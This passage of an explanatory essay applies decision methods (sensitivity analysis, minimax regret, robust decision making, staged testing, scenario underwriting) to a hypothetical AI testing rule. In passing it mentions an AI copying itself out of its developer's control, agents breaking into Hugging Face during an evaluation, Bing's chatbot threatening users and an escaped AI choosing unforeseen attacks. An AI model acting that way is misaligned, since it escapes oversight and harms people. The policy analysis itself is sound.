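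Here, though, the result is misleading because the one-way table doesn't show what happens when several inputs change together. If the rule removed 20 percent of the risk and cost $1 billion, its net benefit would be $1 billion a year at the central probability of 0.1 percent. If it removed 2 percent and cost $10 billion, it would lose $8 billion a year even at the worried analyst's 1 percent. The break-even probability ranges from 0.05 to 5 percent, depending on the rule's cost and how much of the risk it removes.

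The ranking of the inputs also depends on the central values, because the formula multiplies the probability by the share of risk removed. In the table, moving that share from 2 to 20 percent changes the net benefit by $1.8 billion. If the central probability were 1 percent, the same move would change the net benefit by $18 billion, more than either of the other inputs could. At 0.01 percent, the change would be only $180 million.

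Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a cube representing all possible combinations of three inputs. Moving one input at a time from the center stays within the largest sphere that fits inside, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only a quarter of one percent, and the analysis never tests the combinations in the corners.

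### Changing everything at once

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each one, runs a Monte Carlo simulation, and estimates how much of the variation in the results is due to each input.

The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the net benefit, the index for the probability p is

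S = V(E(Y | p)) / V(Y)

Here E(Y | p) is the average net benefit when p has a particular value and the other inputs vary, and V is the variance, a measure of spread. The analyst fixes p at one value, averages over the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of p. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance. It is the share of the total variance that learning p exactly would remove on average.

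If every value in each range is equally likely, the average net benefit rises from about −$5.4 billion when p is 0.01 percent to +$5.5 billion when p is 1 percent. These averages have a variance of 9.9, in squared billions of dollars, out of a total variance of 25.7, so the index for p is 38 percent.

An even spread may not suit the probability, because it gives a 91 percent chance that p is above 0.1 percent. An analyst who is unsure of the order of magnitude might use a logarithmic spread, which makes p as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent. The next table compares the two spreads, each applied to all three inputs, assuming the inputs are independent.

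| | Even spread | Logarithmic spread |
|---|---|---|
| Index for the probability | 38% | 30% |
| Index for the share of risk removed | 27% | 9% |
| Index for the cost | 26% | 49% |
| Joint effect of the first two | 9% | 12% |
| Average net benefit per year | +$0.06 billion | −$2.2 billion |
| Chance that benefits exceed costs | 45% | 18% |

The choice of spread changes both which input matters most and the conclusion. The probability matters most under the even spread. The logarithmic spread makes high probabilities rare, so the cost becomes the larger source of variation in dollars and matters most.

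But a government deciding whether to adopt the rule may care more about whether the ratio of benefits to costs is above 1 than about the exact dollar amount. If the analyst uses the logarithmic spread and measures variation in the logarithm of that ratio, the probability accounts for 67 percent of the variation and the other two inputs for about 17 percent each.

Even this result follows from the ranges. The probability dominates because its range covers a factor of 100, while the others cover a factor of 10. If experts narrowed the probability to a tenfold range, each input would account for a third of the variance. A Sobol index therefore shows how an analyst's uncertainty about the inputs affects the result, but not whether the analyst is uncertain about the right things.

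### What would it be worth to find out?

The value of information is how much better a decision should turn out if someone reduces a given uncertainty first. Suppose a regulator thinks the worried analyst and the skeptic are equally likely to be right about the probability, and accepts the original cost of $2 billion and the one-tenth reduction in risk. Adopting the rule gains $8 billion a year if the worried analyst is right and loses $1.9 billion if the skeptic is. The average is a gain of $3.05 billion, so the regulator adopts the rule.

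If the regulator could learn who was right before deciding, it would adopt the rule only when the worried analyst was right. The average gain would be half of $8 billion, or $4 billion. The information is therefore worth $950 million a year.

Real studies are less reliable, and a study has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose a study is right 80 percent of the time. Even if its result supported the skeptic's view, the rule would still have an expected net benefit of $80 million a year, so the regulator would adopt it and the study would be worth nothing. A study that was right 90 percent of the time could reverse the decision, and would be worth about $455 million a year.

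The same method can rank the three uncertain inputs over their full ranges. The table shows how much it would be worth per year to learn each one exactly.

| Input | Even spread | Logarithmic spread |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1.33 billion | $260 million |
| Share of risk removed | $1.11 billion | $8 million |
| Cost | $1.10 billion | $83 million |

Under the logarithmic spread, the cost causes the most variation in dollars, but learning the probability is worth three times as much as learning the cost. The regulator would initially reject the rule, and discovering that the probability is high would reveal a much larger missed gain than discovering that the cost is low. Saltelli and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis to choose which inputs to study further, but an analyst who followed the dollar-based Sobol index here would study the wrong one.

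These values also depend on the regulator's prior. Only someone certain of the answer would see no value in further research. A regulator who was 99 percent sure that the skeptic was right would reject the rule, but would still gain an average of $80 million a year from learning the truth. This gives people with very different priors a reason to support the same research, provided it is possible. Research on the effectiveness of safety methods is more likely to be possible than research on the probability of catastrophe.

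### Checking the analysts as well as the inputs

Many researchers still test sensitivity by changing one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017, that used sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. In 57 of them, the researchers varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, where this method is unsound. In another 125, the reviewers could not tell which method the researchers had used or whether the model was linear.

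The failure rate is 20 percent with all unclear papers counted as sound, 37 percent with them left out, and 65 percent with them all counted as flawed. The lowest figure has the best support, since poor reporting doesn't prove a poor method. The reviewers advocate global methods and set the standard themselves, but their mathematical objection to one-at-a-time analysis doesn't depend on that. They did not look specifically at government cost-benefit analyses, so the rate for those could be higher or lower.

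One reason for the habit is that the results are easy to explain, because any change in them must come from the input that moved. Another is that a full analysis can produce a range that an agency does not want to publish. For the testing rule, that range runs from a loss of almost $10 billion a year to a gain of $19 billion. An analyst could make the rule break even or better in every run by keeping the probability above 0.5 percent, the share of risk removed above 10 percent and the cost below $5 billion. Capping the probability at 0.05 percent would ensure that the rule never showed a net gain.

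*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes sensitivity auditing to catch this kind of manipulation. Auditors examine the whole process behind a model, including who built it and why. They look for hidden assumptions, check whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainties, and ask whether the model addresses the right question. They are also supposed to involve people outside the modelers' field, including those the policy affects.

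Understating uncertainty makes a result look firm, while overstating it can delay a rule, as tobacco companies did when they exaggerated doubts about whether smoking was harmful. To guard against both, the economist Edward Leamer suggested that the range of assumptions should be wide enough to be credible and the range of results still narrow enough to be useful. By that standard, no conclusion about the testing rule is robust. Saltelli and colleagues also criticize both the Stern Review and its opponents for treating highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, as if they were known, and for appearing to use models to support positions they already held.

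But an incomplete analysis does not prove bad faith. A modeler replies in *Whether environmental modellers are wrong* that scientists may lack computing power, time or statistical training, and that accusing them of political motives makes them less willing to widen their ranges. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that journals and regulators could require an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis with every model, along with a discussion of its purpose and funding when relevant. Because this requirement would apply to every model, it would not imply that any particular modeler had acted in bad faith.

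The Dutch government asked a public health institute how many cases of childhood leukemia power lines would cause if their statistical link with the disease were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of 110. Researchers later found 35 assumptions behind the figure, some of them implicit. Experts, including some from the institute, ranked the assumption that the link was causal as the most influential, and the more influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the number of houses near the lines would not have tested the causal assumption.

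### What no range includes

An input that the analyst holds fixed automatically has a sensitivity index of zero. All the calculations for the testing rule fixed the loss at $10 trillion. If the loss could range from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, with the same logarithmic spread as the other inputs, the loss and the probability would each account for 40 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the benefit-cost ratio. The probability's earlier share was as high as 67 percent partly because the loss was fixed.

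Treating the inputs as independent can also distort the result. Catastrophe may be likely because AI systems are hard to test, in which case the rule would remove a smaller share of the risk when the risk is high. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 1 percent risk of which the rule removes 2 percent, and one with a 0.01 percent risk of which it removes 20 percent. The expected benefit is $1.1 billion a year. Treating the same values as independent would raise it to about $5.6 billion, so a rule that costs $2 billion a year would appear worthwhile when it is not.

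An analyst can repair both omissions after noticing them, but the results won't reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out. Engineers assessing Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, used a model with 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimeter a year. Scientists then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, so water had traveled down within decades. The revised rate was about 3 meters a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. The engineers had modeled the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through cracks. They could have tried every combination of values within their ranges without discovering this.

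The range for the testing rule's effectiveness has a similar gap. It starts at 2 percent, which leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions could increase the risk. If the rule raised a 1 percent annual risk by a twentieth, it would do $5 billion of expected harm a year on top of its cost. An analyst can include a negative value only after someone has thought of a mechanism for such an increase and argued for it.

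## Can policies be compared when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Sensitivity analysis can show that the verdict on the AI testing rule depends on a disputed probability, but the government still has to adopt or reject the rule. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose between policies without assigning probabilities. The least controversial is dominance. A government should prefer one policy to another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. But dominance can't settle this dispute, because the testing rule is better than no rule if the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 percent and worse if it is 0.01 percent.

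### Maximin and minimax regret

When no policy dominates, a government can use maximin and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic, and in 1951 he suggested minimax regret instead. A policy's regret in a given situation is how much worse it does than the best policy available there. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

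Dominitz and Manski (2025) give formal versions of both rules in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. If w(c, s) is how well policy c does in situation s, and d stands for any available policy, the rules are:

maximin: choose the c with the highest min over s of w(c, s)

minimax regret: choose the c with the lowest max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

Suppose the government accepts that the testing rule costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk, but knows only that the annual risk is between 0.01 and 1 percent. The table shows the total expected cost per year, which is the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe plus the cost of any rule.

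| Annual risk | Total cost without the rule | Total cost with the rule | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $2.9 billion | zero | $1.9 billion |
| 0.3% | $30 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion | zero |
| 1% | $100 billion | $92 billion | $8 billion | zero |

Maximin favors the rule because the highest total cost is $92 billion with it and $100 billion without it. Minimax regret also favors the rule, because the largest possible regret is $1.9 billion a year from adopting it and $8 billion from rejecting it.

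Maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out, though people sometimes confuse them. Suppose the government also fears that the rule could backfire and raise the risk by a twentieth. The highest total cost with the rule is then $107 billion, so a government using maximin would reject it. A government using minimax regret would still narrowly favor the rule, because the largest regret is $7 billion with it and $8 billion without it.

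### The range takes over from the prior

If the government lowers the top of its range from 1 to 0.3 percent, the largest regret without the rule falls from $8 billion to $1 billion. The largest regret with the rule is still $1.9 billion, so under minimax regret the government should now reject the rule. The verdict changes when the top of the range is 0.39 percent. Two officials who both refuse to estimate the probability will therefore reach opposite verdicts if one thinks it could be as high as 1 percent and the other thinks it could be no higher than 0.3 percent.

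*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains why. In a choice between a status quo and a new policy with an uncertain result, minimax regret gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation that uses the midpoint of the probability range. The midpoint of 0.01 and 1 percent is about 0.5 percent, above the testing rule's break-even probability of 0.2 percent, while the midpoint of 0.01 and 0.3 percent is about 0.16 percent, below it. A government that uses minimax regret here acts as if it had a prior, and that prior depends mostly on the highest probability it is willing to consider.

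The government also has to decide what counts as a situation. In the table, each situation is a level of risk. The government could instead define situations by what happens in a year: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that the rule would prevent, or a catastrophe that happens despite the rule. The worst outcome without the rule would then be a $10 trillion loss, and the worst outcome with it would be the same loss plus $2 billion for the tests. Under maximin, the government would reject the rule, because it makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't improve the worst outcome. Under minimax regret, the government would adopt the rule however small the risk, as long as the rule cost less than $5 trillion a year. For a rule that removes only part of the risk, Tokson's maximin argument therefore depends on defining situations as levels of risk.

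In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out another problem with minimax regret, which is that adding an option can change the choice between the others even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the risk is between 0.01 and 0.3 percent, so minimax regret rejects the testing rule. A legislator then proposes a stricter rule that would cost $10 billion a year and halve the risk. At a risk of 0.3 percent, the strict rule would be $4 billion better than the testing rule and $5 billion better than no rule. At 0.01 percent, it would be $9.5 billion worse than no rule. The testing rule now has the smallest maximum regret, at $4 billion, compared with $5 billion for no rule and $9.5 billion for the strict rule. The government therefore adopts the testing rule, which it would have rejected if nobody had proposed the strict one.

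Dominitz and Manski accept that the chosen policy "can vary markedly" with the situations an analyst includes. They criticize ranges that are too narrow for the evidence, which they call incredible certitude, and ranges so wide that they ignore what people know. They recommend starting with weak assumptions and adding stronger ones step by step, to see what each contributes. This works best when data can rule out part of the range, as they often can in medicine or economics, but for AI catastrophe the data rule out very little.

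Climate researchers have an advantage because they can compare many published models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests each policy in 100 states of the world and finds that minimax regret favors faster cuts in emissions. It also considers the policy with the lowest average regret. Choosing that policy is equivalent to giving each state a probability of 1 percent and maximizing expected value, so this version has an explicit prior.

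### When should a government plan for the worst?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein defends maximin for a limited set of cases. He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the alternatives could end in disaster. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles, one that ends with either $100 or being shot, and another that ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would sensibly choose the second and give up the chance of an extra $50.

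Many economists object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the odds are known. It would be absurd to turn down a near-certain fortune because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows that the chance is one in a million. Milton Friedman denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein answers that the choices of his two Labrador retrievers also reveal probabilities, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

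Sunstein considers the strongest objection to be that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. He also accepts that maximin can be ruinous. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes, all of unknown probability, might have nothing left to prevent serious harms that are 90 percent likely. He therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would give up to avoid it. He thinks they can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

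The testing rule does fairly well by this standard. It costs less than a hundredth of a percent of US GDP, and the catastrophe would cost about a third of a year's GDP. A ban on advanced AI would be much harder to justify, because it would also give up any medical and economic benefits.

However, Gardiner says maximin applies only to realistic threats, and deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgment of probability. In 2006 he considered genetically modified crops a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier said the same of nuclear power. But Sunstein, who supports strong precautions against genuine catastrophes, says both examples now look badly out of date.

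### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organization RAND described a more practical approach, robust decision making. It tests policies across many possible futures to find those that do acceptably in most of them. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is to improve decisions without first having to improve predictions.

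Analysts first ask the people involved in a decision which policies they are considering, what they want to achieve and what they are unsure about. They then run a computer model of each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They search the results for simple conditions that separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds. They use these conditions to revise the policy, then test the new version in the same way.

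A small version for the AI testing rule might use three values for each uncertain input. The annual risk could be 0.01, 0.2 or 1 percent, the share of the risk removed could be 2, 10 or 20 percent, and the yearly cost could be $1 billion, $3 billion or $9 billion. The rule's costs exceed its benefits in 17 of the 27 combinations. It fails in all nine combinations with the lowest risk, and in five of the other six in which the tests remove only 2 percent of the risk. The remaining three failures combine a risk of 0.2 percent with a cost of $3 billion or more.

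The government could guard against the tests being ineffective by starting with a trial and ending the rule if the tests missed most of the faults that researchers deliberately planted. It could also cap the cost. But it could not write a similar condition for the possibility that the lowest risk estimate is correct, because a few years without a catastrophe would not distinguish a risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.2 percent.

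Robust decision making only postpones the argument about probability. Once analysts know the conditions under which a policy fails, somebody still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Analysts can't settle this by counting futures, just as they couldn't with Krishnan's thousand possible worlds. If analysts added a risk of 0.03 percent to the miniature version, the rule would fail in all nine new futures, and its failure rate would rise from 63 to 72 percent without any new evidence.

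The method has influenced real decisions. Nidhi Kalra and colleagues used it with the water utility of Lima, Peru, as they describe in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (2015). The utility had a long-term plan for new projects but did not know how the climate or demand would change. The analysis showed that the utility could provide a reliable supply without building everything in the plan, which would save about $600 million, or 25 percent of the investment. It also helped the utility decide which projects to postpone until it knew more. This account comes from the people who did the work. They also had an advantage that analysts of AI lack, because engineers understand how rivers, reservoirs and pipes supply a city.

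An experiment gives more direct evidence that the approach affects people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases. That may be wise, but it also means an official can make a group more cautious by presenting scenarios instead of a forecast.

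### Has anyone tried this for AI policy?

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for an AI safety rule. The LessWrong post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software to test think tanks' plans in tens of thousands of scenarios, and its author isn't aware of anyone doing such work. Its example of a shock that could upset many plans at once is a naval blockade of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The post also warns that if several think tanks relied on the same model, they might all fail in situations the model left out.

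RAND used a different method in a one-day AI workshop in June 2024. Twelve business leaders, technologists and current and former officials imagined two desirable futures in 2045 and worked out which decisions might lead to them. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that the participants discussed more flexible regulation and the danger of monopolies. The workshop deliberately left out disasters, and the organizers did not formally measure whether it had improved anyone's thinking.

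The closest match in policy research is Mengesha's (2026) proposal in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In their safety policies, AI companies state when they will tighten their own precautions, but rarely how they will work with others if those precautions fail. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a registry of emergency scenarios, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

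People can say what they would do in an emergency without agreeing on how likely it is, so the registry avoids much of the dispute about probability. But someone has to choose the scenarios, and preparing for them costs money. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more freedom. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to build scenarios from forecasts and decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans.

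### Testing in stages

A government can also choose a policy that changes as it learns. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how to regulate an AI system when its developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm it might do. Under their best policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow an immediate release or limit the system to a test group. After a test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

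Taxing harm, which economists usually recommend, works badly here. If developers pay for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. If they pay for expected harm in advance, the regulator has to adjust the tax for each developer's optimism, and developers can lower their bills by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that taxes after the fact fail when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay, as it would in a $10 trillion catastrophe. The two-stage policy avoids these problems because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

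When an immediate release is too risky, the best size for the test group, up to a maximum of κ, is

κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

Here N is the population, κ is the number of testers that guarantees useful information, and α determines how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of testers. Λ is the expected benefit of learning divided by the expected net harm from each additional user during the test. Suppose N is 300 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.002. The best test group is then 90,000 people, which has a 30 percent chance of producing useful information. Doubling Λ would make the best group four times as large.

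The regulator calculates Λ from society's expectations of harm, so this policy still requires a prior. Its advantage is that the regulator makes the final decision after the test, when good evidence may matter more than the prior. Financial regulators use a similar approach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies try new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

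The model also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. That is reasonable for an app that gives bad financial advice, but a developer can't withdraw an AI model that people have already downloaded. The test can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation. For the most dangerous systems, a regulator would need to start with isolated tests and check that the isolation works before involving the public.

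### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone is going to collect it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that AI companies often have reasons not to collect it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue them.

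Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register them or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because a government that knows little has more to gain from the information those rules provide.

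They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and reports on how companies monitor their systems after release. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protection through SB 53.

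The running example's testing rule is substantive, because a developer that fails the tests can't release its system. A weaker version could require developers to run the tests and publish the results. It would probably prevent fewer catastrophes, but would cost less and might show how well the tests work. People with very different priors could support this version, because better information is valuable even to a regulator who is fairly sure of the answer.

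Casper and colleagues consider process rules a light burden, partly because large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That is convincing for registration, which is mostly paperwork. Outside risk assessments take more time and staff, and their cost would matter more to small developers. Some critics fear a regulatory ratchet. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. But incident reports record what went wrong and not what people gained, so a government that relied on them would need to study the benefits of AI separately.

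### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as ungrounded, but they too want governments to reduce uncertainty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they prefer policies that help even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible, especially those that make society more resilient. Better defenses against cyberattacks, for example, are useful whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system that has escaped control. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly used the phrase "no-regrets" for the government actions that experts and members of Congress discussed at a meeting on advanced AI.

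People who disagree completely about the risk can still agree on a policy whose other benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the AI testing rule also caught ordinary software faults that would have cost $2.5 billion a year. Those savings would exceed the rule's $2 billion cost, so it would be better than no rule at any probability of catastrophe, including zero.

But this preference becomes much more controversial if a government treats it as a requirement. Requiring every policy to pay for itself without the catastrophe has the same effect as assuming that the probability of catastrophe is zero. If the rule's benefit from ordinary faults were only $1.5 billion a year, the rule would have a net cost of $500 million a year at zero risk. The government would have to reject it, even though it would break even at an annual risk of 0.05 percent and gain $9.5 billion a year at the worried analyst's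 1 percent.

*AI as Normal Technology* classes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war. In a related objection, the AI Futures Project argues that the two differ only in degree. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, and in one exchange, two skilled groups' estimates of the annual risk of dying in such a war differed by a factor of ten. In both cases, a single unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own.

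This argument works against the idea that nuclear war has an objective probability and AI catastrophe does not. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, which is about whether research could show that a risk is zero. A researcher might discover that a certain kind of AI system never develops dangerous goals, but no study could show that there will never be a nuclear war. Still, knowing that research might settle a question doesn't help a government decide what to do in the meantime.

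The AI Futures Project's other example of that waiting period is Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. Some people extrapolated from rapid growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others thought extrapolating required too many unproven assumptions and relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The people who extrapolated were right, and governments that waited for proof lost time when precautions would have been most useful.

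One example chosen with hindsight can't show how often such warnings are correct, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that others, such as those about Halley's Comet in 1910, were wrong. It also infers that Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to neglect speculative risks, but their essay doesn't recommend this and calls for research and resilience. Both sides could therefore support incident reporting and stronger cyberdefenses now. They are much less likely to agree on a long pause in AI development, because it would be expensive and would achieve little if the danger turned out not to be real.

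## Can speculation itself be made more reliable?

Analysts using robust decision making test a policy in thousands of possible futures, but this doesn't help against a danger that nobody included in any of them, such as the cracks at Yucca Mountain. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular search for missing dangers. One group would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would estimate how often each catastrophe might happen and how much it would cost.

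### A car bomb in Atlanta

The precedent is an exercise the US Treasury runs for its terrorism insurance program. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. A light wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers northeast. Insurers had to estimate their claims for property damage, lost business and medical treatment for workers in the area.

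No such attack has ever happened, but an insurer can still give a useful answer because it knows which buildings and employers it covers. The location and wind direction determine which policies would pay out. However, the Treasury asks mainly about losses, not the probability of an attack, so the exercise is a good precedent for estimating L in the cost-benefit formula but a weak one for estimating p.

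Carpenter and colleagues propose that underwriters estimate both. A government agency, company or nonprofit would write a scenario as a chain of events, stating who does what at each stage. While working on the scenario, the underwriters would also update their estimates for disasters that had occurred. The organization would combine all the estimates, publish the scenario with the new total, and start again with another scenario.

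In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers in New York to it. A good scenario includes at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. Here, the government could require an alert when someone asks an AI system for such a chemical, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients. Finding precautions like this may be the most dependable benefit of writing scenarios, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if nobody knows the scenario's probability.

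### What does an analyst miss by not speculating?

Carpenter and colleagues calculate the expected loss per year as

λ × ξ

Here λ is the average number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event. Records provide both numbers for past events. For example, four accidents in 20 years with total losses of $12 billion give a frequency of 0.2 a year, an average loss of $3 billion and an expected loss of $0.6 billion a year. The underwriters have to supply both numbers themselves when the events are imagined.

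Now suppose another analyst does no organized speculation and notices only a share π of the imagined risks. Compared with the underwriters' estimate, this analyst's expected loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If the underwriters expect a $1 trillion catastrophe once in a thousand years, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst with a π of 0.2 would count only $0.2 billion of it.

This result compares the analyst with the underwriters, not with the truth. The paper assumes that someone who doesn't speculate can't have a better estimate than someone who does. It allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assumes that those errors average zero. The next table shows how far each estimate would be from the truth without those assumptions.

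| True frequency per year | True expected loss | Underwriters' error | Other analyst's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $2 billion | −$1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 0.001 | $1 billion | zero | −$0.8 billion |
| 0.0005 | $0.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 0.0001 | $0.1 billion | +$0.9 billion | +$0.1 billion |

If the underwriters overstate the frequency tenfold, as in the last row, the analyst who mostly ignored the scenario is much closer to the truth. In general, that analyst is closer whenever the underwriters overstate the expected loss by more than a factor of 2/(1 + π), which is about 1.7 here and never more than 2. Forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree by factors of a hundred, so an error of that size would not be unusual.

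Being closer to the truth doesn't always lead to a better decision, though. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk. A government that relied on the underwriters' estimate in the last row would adopt the precaution and waste $40 million a year. A government that relied on the other analyst's estimate in the first row would reject it and give up $150 million a year. The waste can't exceed the cost of the precaution, but the missed benefit can. This is a reason to speculate about disasters that are cheap to prevent, but a much weaker one when the precaution is expensive.

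### Anxious writers and calm underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens when people exaggerate. They are concerned about "red line" events, whose expected loss is large enough for a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, speculation can trigger an unjustified ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, because the model averages repeated estimates of the same risk. An overestimate of $10 billion a year in one round adds $5 billion to an average of two rounds, but only $0.5 billion to an average of twenty. Averaging doesn't help when the scenarios describe different risks, because their losses have to be added together.

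If only the writers are anxious, separating the two jobs can help. The underwriters did not invent the story, so they may find it easier to call it extremely unlikely. In the model, speculation improves the estimate if the underwriters lower their frequency estimates enough as the imagined disaster gets more extreme. The paper assumes that underwriters may react this way but does not test this.

Detail can make a story seem more likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two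 countries would break off relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, although both events together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone.

A long list of scenarios can also push the total up. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler report that students put the chance that a death had natural causes at 58 percent, on average. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 percent. Underwriters who price the risk of a car bomb in Atlanta, another in Boston and forty more elsewhere could easily make the same mistake. They could guard against it by first estimating how often such a bomb would explode anywhere in the country, then dividing that frequency among the cities.

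The paper acknowledges other limits. Writers may prefer dramatic disasters or ones in fields they know. The model treats disasters as independent, although real ones can set off others. Publishing scenarios could give terrorists ideas, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose an attack that people had not prepared for. Some scenarios might therefore have to stay secret, making them harder for outsiders to check. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so its results can't justify a ban by themselves.

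Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even biased speculation gives a better estimate of risk than no speculation, provided it produces new scenarios. In the table, this is false if the bias more than doubles the estimate. They also suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful. A trial would show whether it produces new precautions, but it could take centuries to show whether the frequencies were right.

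### Six steps to a catastrophe

An analyst can split one route to disaster into steps that must all happen, instead of listing many disasters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

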